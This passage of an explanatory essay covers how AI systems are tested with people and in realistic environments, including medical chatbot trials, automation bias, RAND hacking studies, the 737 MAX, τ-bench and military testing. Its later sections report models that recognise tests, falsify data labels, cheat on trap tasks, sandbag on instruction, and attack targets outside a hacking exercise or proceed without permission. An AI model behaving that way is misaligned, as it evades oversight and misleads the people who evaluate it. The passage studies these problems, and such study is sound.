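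The second drop happened partly because participants had no good way to tell the models' right suggestions from the wrong ones. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One participant relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

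The comparison slightly favours the models. They received a complete account written by doctors, and naming one relevant condition was enough to score, which rewards long lists. The participants were also not ill, and real pain or fear might make people more or less careful. Still, patients will not normally have a doctor's summary of their symptoms to paste into a chatbot, so the score with the full scenario applies to few users.

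Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, about the same medical conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded.

They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. For choosing a course of action, scenarios that were harder for simulated patients were only slightly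 harder for real people. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the system and worked on the wrong scenarios.

### Accepting too much and too little

Ordinary patients may be unable to judge a model's suggestions, and experts have trouble too. *Automation bias* is the uncritical acceptance of automated recommendations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) measured it in a trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without AI. In 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, a pathologist became less accurate by adopting a wrong prediction. That is about 0.2% of the AI-assisted readings, but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong.

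A small trial with an accurate model could easily miss whether people accept the model's errors, because the model would make few of them. Testers can introduce errors deliberately instead. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions, describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing them visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

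People also reject or overlook good advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They then corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors, depending on the physician. More than half of the errors remained, although the AI may also have been wrong in some of those cases.

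Simple arithmetic shows how these two habits combine. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person reviews each answer. The person corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Together they are right in

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

of cases, which is better than the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *a* × *s*. Take a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrules 5% of right answers. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the pair reaches 78.5%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer brings the result down to 92.25%. The reviewer has not got any worse, but there are now far more right answers to spoil than errors to correct. Someone who learns never to interfere will match the AI exactly, and will then be useless as a safeguard.

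*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. This is solid evidence that people and AI can do better together than either does alone, but it comes mainly from tasks at which people were still better.

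The arithmetic also treats the AI's accuracy as fixed, when the person may change it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 versions of eight models 61 difficult published cases, either alone or with a doctor's opinion attached. An expert opinion made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely on average to include the correct diagnosis, partly because they could copy it from the expert's list. An opinion that omitted the correct diagnosis made them 5.4 points less likely to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers scripted these opinions, so the experiment measures how easily doctors can mislead a model, not how often they do. It still shows that a model's accuracy may differ between working alone and working with a doctor.

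### Will better models or interfaces close the gap?

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024 and describe their result as a lower bound on performance. A stronger model might ask for the missing symptoms, make fewer mistakes and give clearer explanations. The gap will probably shrink, and it has already shrunk somewhat.

The first drop, from what patients know to what they type, looks the most fixable. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on 13,917 Fitbit users who reported their own symptoms. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. The other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis, and their accuracy was 27.57% higher on average. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those that asked standard medical history questions and those that chose their own. A chatbot was counted as accurate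 if its top five diagnoses included the one the user later reported from a doctor, and only 1,228 users reported one. The study did not measure the second drop, because it did not score what users decided to do after seeing the list.

That drop persists in trials with newer models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) now includes a randomised trial with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. In the trial, 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any tool they liked. AI access improved the plans, but they still scored below those that many AI systems produced alone. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and often left its valuable suggestions out of their plans.

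Wu and colleagues calculated that plans combining the physicians' ideas with those omitted suggestions would have been better than both the physicians' plans and the AI's. This suggests that each set of plans contained good ideas that the other lacked. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the calculation adds the suggestions that experts had judged valuable, and a busy physician would have to identify them without the experts' help.

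A better interface might make the advice harder to miss. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant built into the medical record at 16 Kenyan clinics. It checked each consultation automatically, so clinicians did not have to open a chatbot or think of a question. The trial randomised 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients in 2025. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

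The assistant improved the clinicians' notes, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The trial is still good evidence against a large benefit, at least when clinicians are free to disregard the advice.

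The most recent overview, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found much the same across many fields. It used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The 2024 meta-analysis, also by Vaccaro and colleagues, had found a shortfall of 0.23. The two analyses cover almost entirely different studies, so the gap has not necessarily widened, but there is little sign that it is closing.

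The studies behind these averages differed widely, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. They did find better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. This fits the arithmetic above, because someone doing a separate part of the job has fewer chances to spoil the AI's right answers. But the studies in which people and AI divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

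Much of the disagreement about whether people help or hinder comes from the choice of comparison. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. A trial without an AI-only group would have reported the 14-point gain over people alone and missed the 4-point loss relative to the AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model identified the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. That is a very large benefit to the students, but the comparison doesn't show whether they did better than the model would have done alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues collected included the AI working alone.

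### When the agent no longer needs the person

Two studies by the research institute RAND show how quickly a result about people and AI can go out of date. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants received three sets of hacking challenges, and each set was made up of the successive stages of an attack. Only half the participants had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

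At nearly every skill level, AI access made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole set. On the easiest set, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance. Almost nobody completed the harder sets, with or without AI. The models seemed to help novices most with the first questions, and this early help may have given them the basic skills or the motivation to continue. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model decline to answer at least once, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

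In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run its own programs, using the 4.6 versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to get around processes that had stopped responding.

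The second study used newer models, ran them as agents that could act for themselves instead of as chatbots, and replaced the participants with researchers who gave minimal supervision. Any of the three could account for much of the improvement, so it does not show that the participants in the first trial had been holding the AI back. Separating the effects of these changes would require further tests, such as running the 2025 models as agents or giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots. One model also benefited from progress that another had left behind on the target system, so not every run started from the same point.

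The two studies therefore do not show that people lower performance, but they do show limits to what a trial with people can establish. The first trial's finding applies to people using 2025 chatbots. Within months, novices could carry out such attacks with AI because they no longer had to understand the AI's advice or act on it themselves. A test of the agent alone gives earlier warning of a risk like this than a test of people with a chatbot. However, the agent test still left out the people who would defend the target systems.

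Whether people lower measured performance depends heavily on whether the system can do without them. A medical system cannot do without the patient in the way a hacking agent can do without its user, because only the patient knows where it hurts, and the patient has to decide whether to go to hospital. The agent can also check its own answer to a hacking challenge, whereas a wrong diagnosis may look convincing to everyone in the conversation.

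### Pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

People matter most where designers rely on them to step in when the system fails. To do that, people need *situation awareness*, an accurate picture of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They can lose it after watching automation work smoothly for a long time, or when too much happens at once. A reviewer who would spot an error with enough time may then have only seconds to find it.

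The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined such a case in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The report concerns MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, but like many AI systems it depended on people. The pilots were supposed to notice if it acted when it should not, and stop it.

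Boeing had tested this with pilots in a flight simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser, the movable tail surface that MCAS controlled, move as it would if MCAS activated by mistake. The pilots could see a cockpit wheel turning, feel the controls getting heavier and notice the nose going down. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determined how strict the design's safety requirements would be.

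In both crashes, MCAS activated because one sensor gave a false reading. That reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's tests produced none of these warnings because the engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," the NTSB's Dana Schulze told reporters, according to HeraldNet.

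The same kind of fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, so three crews faced it, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew on the earlier flight countered several nose-down movements before switching off the electric control of the stabiliser. They turned it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and flew the rest of the way by hand. The crew on the next flight countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the cutout switches, but by then they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Based on flight data, the switches appear to have been back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

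According to research the NTSB cites, competing alerts can exceed people's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. A more realistic simulator test would have checked the assumption behind the hazard classification under the conditions where that assumption mattered, though it might not have prevented either crash. The NTSB was working from preliminary findings, and it notes that design, training and the pilots' earlier experience can all affect how crews respond.

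This case is harder than the medical ones because Boeing did include people in its tests. Real pilots flew a simulator that responded to them, so the test was coupled, but it left out the fault's other effects. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to evaluate the pilots' response regardless of the underlying cause, which would have been reasonable if the cause had affected nothing else in the cockpit.

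The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany such a failure whenever they assume that pilots will respond correctly. To do this, a manufacturer has to trace a fault from the sensor through every system that uses its data before deciding what pilots in the simulator should see, hear and feel. The NTSB also called for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots' responses. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design.

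## What a test environment has to reproduce

Boeing's simulator tests had realistic pilots but unrealistic alarms. Three terms help describe such differences. *Fidelity* is how closely each part copies its real counterpart, *representativeness* is how well the mix of conditions matches the mix found in use, and *difficulty* is how often the tested system fails. Difficulty therefore depends on the system as well as the task, and it usually falls as systems improve.

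### Realistic for which decision?

Suppose an airline wants to test an agent that handles bookings. It could connect the agent to a full copy of its reservation software and ask only for departure times. The test would have high fidelity, but the requests would be easy and unlike those of a normal day. The airline could instead run a random sample of last month's requests on a crude mock-up with a few dozen flights. That test would have a realistic mix of requests but low fidelity, and it might still be easy if most customers want something simple.

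A test can also be hard without being faithful or representative. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-Bench, includes airline tasks built from 300 made-up flights between 20 US cities, with intricate rules on baggage and refunds. GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed only 35.2% of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of the same model with nearly opposite strengths. One uses conversations modelled on difficult cases from actual use, which OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use. The other, the Codex simulation, reruns 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. These tasks represent work at OpenAI well, though perhaps not its customers' work. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in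 only 34 of the runs (0.063%), which gives researchers few examples to study.

Which of the two is more realistic depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. The Codex simulation is clearly better for estimating how often Astra will misbehave at OpenAI, while the difficult cases are better for finding out whether Astra handles hard conversations better than the previous model did. The airline likewise needs the right mix of callers if it is deciding whether the agent can answer the phones unsupervised. If it only wants to know whether the agent works with its new reservation software, a few odd requests on a faithful copy of that software could be enough.

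Even a test environment that matches reality in every respect does not suit every decision, because rare events occur in it only as often as they do in reality. If a dangerous condition arises on one flight in 10,000, a representative test of 1,000 flights has about a 90% chance of never including it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A tester who wants to know how the system handles that condition has to add it deliberately, which makes the test less representative.

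### Choosing what goes in

Once the decision is clear, the designer must define where the tested system ends. Everything inside this boundary should be real, while the rest can be simulated. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI included the model and the software and standing instructions that Codex uses in production. In its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its refusals), it left out the filters that protect the finished product. Those scores therefore measure only one layer of protection, and the product should be harder to misuse than they suggest.

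The boundary also determines what the test can measure. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. A tester can check a model's factual accuracy from its outputs alone, but has to include readers in the test to learn whether anyone believes a false claim. The tester has to study the wider systems people share the claim through to learn how it spreads.

Next, the designer chooses which connections to include. The Boeing case suggests that tracing the effects of a fault is a good way to find them. They are easy to overlook when the test runs without them. In τ-bench, for example, only the agent can change the database, so no other customer can take the last seat while the agent is still talking. This hardly affects a test of refund rules, but it matters a lot if the airline wants to know how the agent will manage on a holiday weekend.

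Each connected part can be real, emulated, simulated or absent. *Emulation* runs real software on virtual machines in place of the real installation. *Simulation* replaces the part with a computed stand-in, which for AI agents is usually either ordinary code or a language model that makes up plausible responses. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such stand-ins, explains that free text is easy for language models to produce but does little to keep a simulated world consistent. Code enforces its rules and gives the same result each time, but it only works where someone can state the rules precisely.

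Small errors in a simulation can also add up. The survey cites an experiment in which trained language models predicted the next state of structured text environments with about 99% accuracy. At that accuracy, a 50-step run would have a 61% chance of being error-free if errors were independent. OpenAI combined the two approaches in the Codex simulation. A language model wrote the tools' responses, but it could first run code in a reconstructed copy of the user's files to see what would happen.

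The designer also has to decide which disturbances to add. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training customer-service agents, describes τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench that gives simulated customers different personalities and adds telephone support and telehealth. τ-trait has 218 tasks, but only 18 are in telephone support and 20 in telehealth, so a single task changes the score in either area by at least five percentage points.

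Disturbances are most informative when the tester changes one at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra for OpenAI in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The difference is a clear measure of how much the wording mattered, but neither rate is an estimate of how often such attacks would occur in ordinary use, because AISI deliberately built a tempting situation.

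The records a tester needs depend on what they might later have to explain. A log of successes and failures would have shown that Astra left the exercise. Because AISI also recorded Astra's messages and reasoning, it could see that Astra often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which in some cases it had recognised as automated.

Finally, the designer needs a way to reset everything between runs. Otherwise one run can start with another's progress, as happened in RAND's test of hacking agents. The need to reset can also limit which tasks can be used. OpenAI could include only those Codex tasks whose conversation and files it could recover, and the rest may have been different kinds of tasks. And if a deployed agent keeps memories for months, a tester who wipes them before each run learns only how the agent behaves when new.

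### From recordings to field trials

The resulting environments range from recorded data to trials in actual use. In the table, gains and losses are relative to the row above.

| Environment | What it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Real inputs that are identical for every tested system | Any reaction to the system's outputs |
| Simulation | Reactions, and dangerous or rare conditions on demand | Details of the real thing that the designers did not model |
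| Emulation | Real software with its own faults and limits | Speed and ease of setup |
| People in the loop | Real misunderstandings, habits and judgement | Exact repeatability |
| Field trial | Real stakes, and conditions nobody thought to include | Control over conditions, and protection from the consequences of failure |

Testers do not have to work through these in order, and many environments combine several. Armed forces mix real and simulated equipment in a single exercise, for example, and cybersecurity testers use emulation heavily. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI kept each recorded conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then simulated the rest with the new model, Astra. Astra therefore started from situations that other models had got into, much like a driving planner that takes over from an expert driver. Such a test could miss a tendency to get into trouble gradually over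 a long conversation.

Even a large trial can miss a problem that appears in general use. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. US authorities identified it through a database of reported side effects, then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17.

### How τ-bench works

τ-bench is small enough that all these choices are easy to see. The tested system is a customer-service agent. It has a written policy to follow and a set of tools for reading and changing a database, and it talks to a customer played by another language model. In the retail version, the database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Seven of the agent's 15 tools can change it.

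In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Mei's instructions, which the agent cannot see, are to choose whichever saves more money if she can only do one, and to ask for both amounts. They also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent has to discover that her request conflicts with the policy, work out both savings, explain the choice and record the return.

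When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contained the required information, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output),

where each factor is 1 or 0, so the agent has to get both right. It can phrase its messages however it likes and look things up in any order. Nobody has to judge the conversation, which makes scoring fast and consistent.

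For this to work, every task must have exactly one acceptable outcome. Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent at least 40 times on each retail task and inspected the tasks it rarely or never completed, looking for ambiguities. They acknowledge that tuning the customers' instructions with one agent may have introduced some bias. Requiring a single outcome also excludes requests that a good employee could settle in several ways, which must be common in real customer service.

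Scoring only the final state also ignores how the agent reached it. An agent that returned Mei's water bottle without asking her to confirm would break the policy and still score 1. Failed runs need checking too, because the test itself may be at fault. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions.

In τ-bench, removing the policy from the agent's instructions cut GPT-4o's success rate from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail ones. The model evidently needed only common sense for most of the retail tasks it completed. An airline with unusual rules would therefore learn little from a good retail score, even though the two tests have the same design.

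### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a request correctly today may fail tomorrow if the customer words it differently. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

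In practice, testers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs. There are six ways to pick two of the runs, and three of these pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. The older measure pass@k gives the chance of at least one success. Every pair contains one, so pass@2 is 1. Pass@k suits a programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best, while pass^k suits a customer who gets only one.

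Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. If another agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to deploy safely if its operator can work out which requests to send to a person.

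GPT-4o was between these extremes. It averaged 61.2% on retail tasks, which would have given a pass^8 of about 2% if every task had been equally hard for it. Its actual pass^8 was just under 25%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. But pass^8 only describes repeated attempts at the same request. The chance that GPT-4o would have served eight different, randomly chosen customers without a mistake was still roughly 2%.

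These 2024 scores are out of date. In Yang and Shi's 2026 experiment, Gemini 3 Flash on its own succeeded in more than 90% of telephone-support conversations. Models have improved, but it is hard to say exactly how much, because the tasks differ and scores depend heavily on the simulated customer. *CAST* still uses pass^k, however, for both τ-bench and τ-trait.

### When the system recognises the test

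The simulated world in τ-bench has 50 products, and a capable model might well notice that something is odd. *Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It matters less when the test measures ability, because a model that recognises a maths exam still has to do the maths. The model could fail on purpose, though, and OpenAI found that Astra could do so without detection when instructed to. But recognition can ruin a test of whether a model will behave well when it believes the consequences are real.

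Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.1% and may conclude that the successor is ten times safer. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model might be careless when it thinks nothing in the test is real.

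Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra for OpenAI. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 had reached 27.7% at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

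A model can recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so Anthropic has tried to detect this awareness by examining its models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewing system found signs in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, since a reader cannot correct a safety score without knowing at least the direction of the error.

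An experiment can measure the effect by changing only what the model believes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one task for this comparison and calls the result very tentative. Telling a model outright that it is being tested is also a much stronger hint than a suspiciously tidy database. Still, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other traps but did exploit flaws in a programming task that came from an existing benchmark and was not designed as a trap. This is what one would expect if the model had become better at spotting traps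 without a matching improvement in honesty.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, appears to continue the trend. It showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. His argument is plausible, but it depends on how the awareness affected behaviour, which counting its signs cannot establish.

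### Making tests resemble real use

One response is to build tests from real work, so that the model has fewer signs of a test to notice. Weidinger and colleagues see promise in WildBench, a benchmark that draws on people's natural conversations with chatbots. The Codex simulation goes further by continuing real tasks with the real surrounding software. OpenAI checked its realism by showing GPT-5.6 Sol the original and simulated versions of a run and asking which was real. The model chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

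This is a good result for a simulation of something as varied as office programming, but it is not conclusive. The two versions often came from different models, so the judge may sometimes have detected a model's style instead of a flaw in the simulated tools. The judge could also have missed clues that Astra, a more capable model, would notice. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the 0.76% figure a poor comparison because it came from a mixture of models.

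OpenAI then removed the tasks in which either model had written about being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly more than the 53% reduction across all tasks. The improvement therefore isn't explained by the models writing that they suspected a test, though it could still be explained by suspicion they didn't write down.

More realism is not always possible. AISI could not reasonably let Astra attack real software projects, so language models simulated every tool in that test. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, AISI's results are much weaker evidence about what it would do in reality. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is so, but it notes that other models have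 described real parts of their environment as simulated.

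## How armed forces test AI in realistic settings

Armed forces most need to know how AI will behave in war, but tests cannot fully reproduce combat. For example, testers cannot fire live missiles at an aircraft with a pilot on board to see whether an AI evades them. They therefore gather evidence in stages and combine real equipment with simulation.

### Four kinds of testing

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) divides AI testing into four areas: the model, its integration with other equipment, its use by people, and operational testing. Its AI office, the CDAO, published a framework for each in May 2024, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) turned them into advice for government test teams.

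Suppose an army buys a model that finds vehicles in drone video. In model testing, the test team scores it on video that the developers did not use for training. This mostly evaluates the model in isolation, though it covers robustness and bias as well as accuracy.

In systems-integration testing, the model runs on the drone itself. It may do worse there because engineers had to compress it to fit on the drone's computer, or because the real camera has a dirty lens. The Department of Defense advises teams to finish stand-alone testing first, then connect the parts in stages and test after each one. If the drone carries a second AI component, developers may have to train the two together to make them compatible.

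Human-systems testing also covers the analyst who watches the video. Testers check whether analysts know the model's limits and rely on it about as much as its performance warrants. The guidebook recommends measuring analysts' understanding of the situation, not only by asking them, and observing how they cope when the workload jumps. It also recommends assessing training on typical service members instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

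In operational testing, a whole unit uses the drone to do its job, ideally against an opponent who hides the vehicles. According to the guidebook, an AI will probably behave significantly differently in real use than in isolation or in a laboratory.

The four areas overlap, and the guidebook calls for realistic mission conditions from early in development. One reason is that if training and test data are unrealistic in the same way, testing may not reveal the problem. If the training and test videos both show vehicles parked in open desert, the model will score well and then fail in a town.

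The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see. The data must resemble real operations and include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. Testers must also evaluate the model together with its crew and the rest of the system, and programme managers must decide in advance what would trigger a new test after fielding.

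However, the manual does not apply to generative AI or to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This excludes agents built on language models and AI fighter pilots trained by reinforcement learning, though general rules for operational testing still cover them. The department left out both kinds of AI until test procedures for them mature, and the 2025 guidebook leaves most of its guidance on them to later editions.

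These documents appear to be current. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no replacement up to April 2026 for the guidebook or the general instruction on operational testing. The department added a companion, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, in September 2025. As of March 2026, officials planned to revise the department's weapon test policies by the end of the year, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

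The UK Ministry of Defence's 2026 definition of testing, cited by Richard and colleagues, is broader. It covers collecting and analysing evidence to understand and improve systems, as well as to assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. A failed test can therefore be useful even when nobody is deciding whether to buy anything. The ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), also requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their parts of the organisation, so that someone is accountable for what the evidence shows.

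### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Armed forces distinguish three kinds of participant in military exercises. A *live* participant is a real person operating real equipment, and a *virtual* one is a real person in a simulator. A *constructive* participant, such as a simulated enemy squadron, exists only in software.

Real aircraft, ground simulators and simulated weapons need the same information about where everything is to take part in one exercise. For example, when a real jet has to evade a simulated missile, the jet transmits its position and speed to the simulation, which works out how the missile would steer and sends back the missile's new position. The jet's computer then treats the missile as if the aircraft had detected it. This repeats throughout the flight. A pilot in a ground simulator can join by exchanging the same kind of messages, and appears to the jet as another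 aircraft.

Linking live systems with simulation lets testers add dozens of enemies, repeat a scenario and explore dangerous failures without risking a crew. The 2024 manual requires operational testers to do this for such reasons. US testers also flew part of the F-35 fighter's operational test in a simulator, because open-air ranges could not present enough modern threats.

Exercises that combine real jets with simulated missiles can make an AI seem more capable than it is. If the jet's messages reach the simulation late, the missile steers towards where the jet used to be and is easier to dodge. If the simulation sends the AI the missile's exact position, the exercise doesn't test how the AI copes when a sensor fails to detect the missile.

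The guidebook says that simulation was not yet ready for mission-realistic testing of AI in early 2025. It adds that a simulation validated for conventional equipment will probably need validating again for AI. This seems sensible, because a human pilot might never notice that simulated missiles always turn slightly late, but an AI that has practised against them millions of times could come to depend on the delay.

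### AI pilots in the simulator and in the air

The best-documented attempt to take a military AI from simulation to reality is a series of air combat tests, most of them on the X-62A. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it.

| Test | Aircraft flown by the AI | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight final, August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Human pilot in a simulator |
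| First AI flights, December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft |
| Dogfights, September 2023 | X-62A | F-16 with a human pilot |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missile |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | X-62A | T-38 jet with a human pilot |

The first test was a tournament run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat seven other companies' agents and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. The test was connected, because the pilot could react to everything the agent did, but it was unrealistic in ways that favoured the agent. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in combat.

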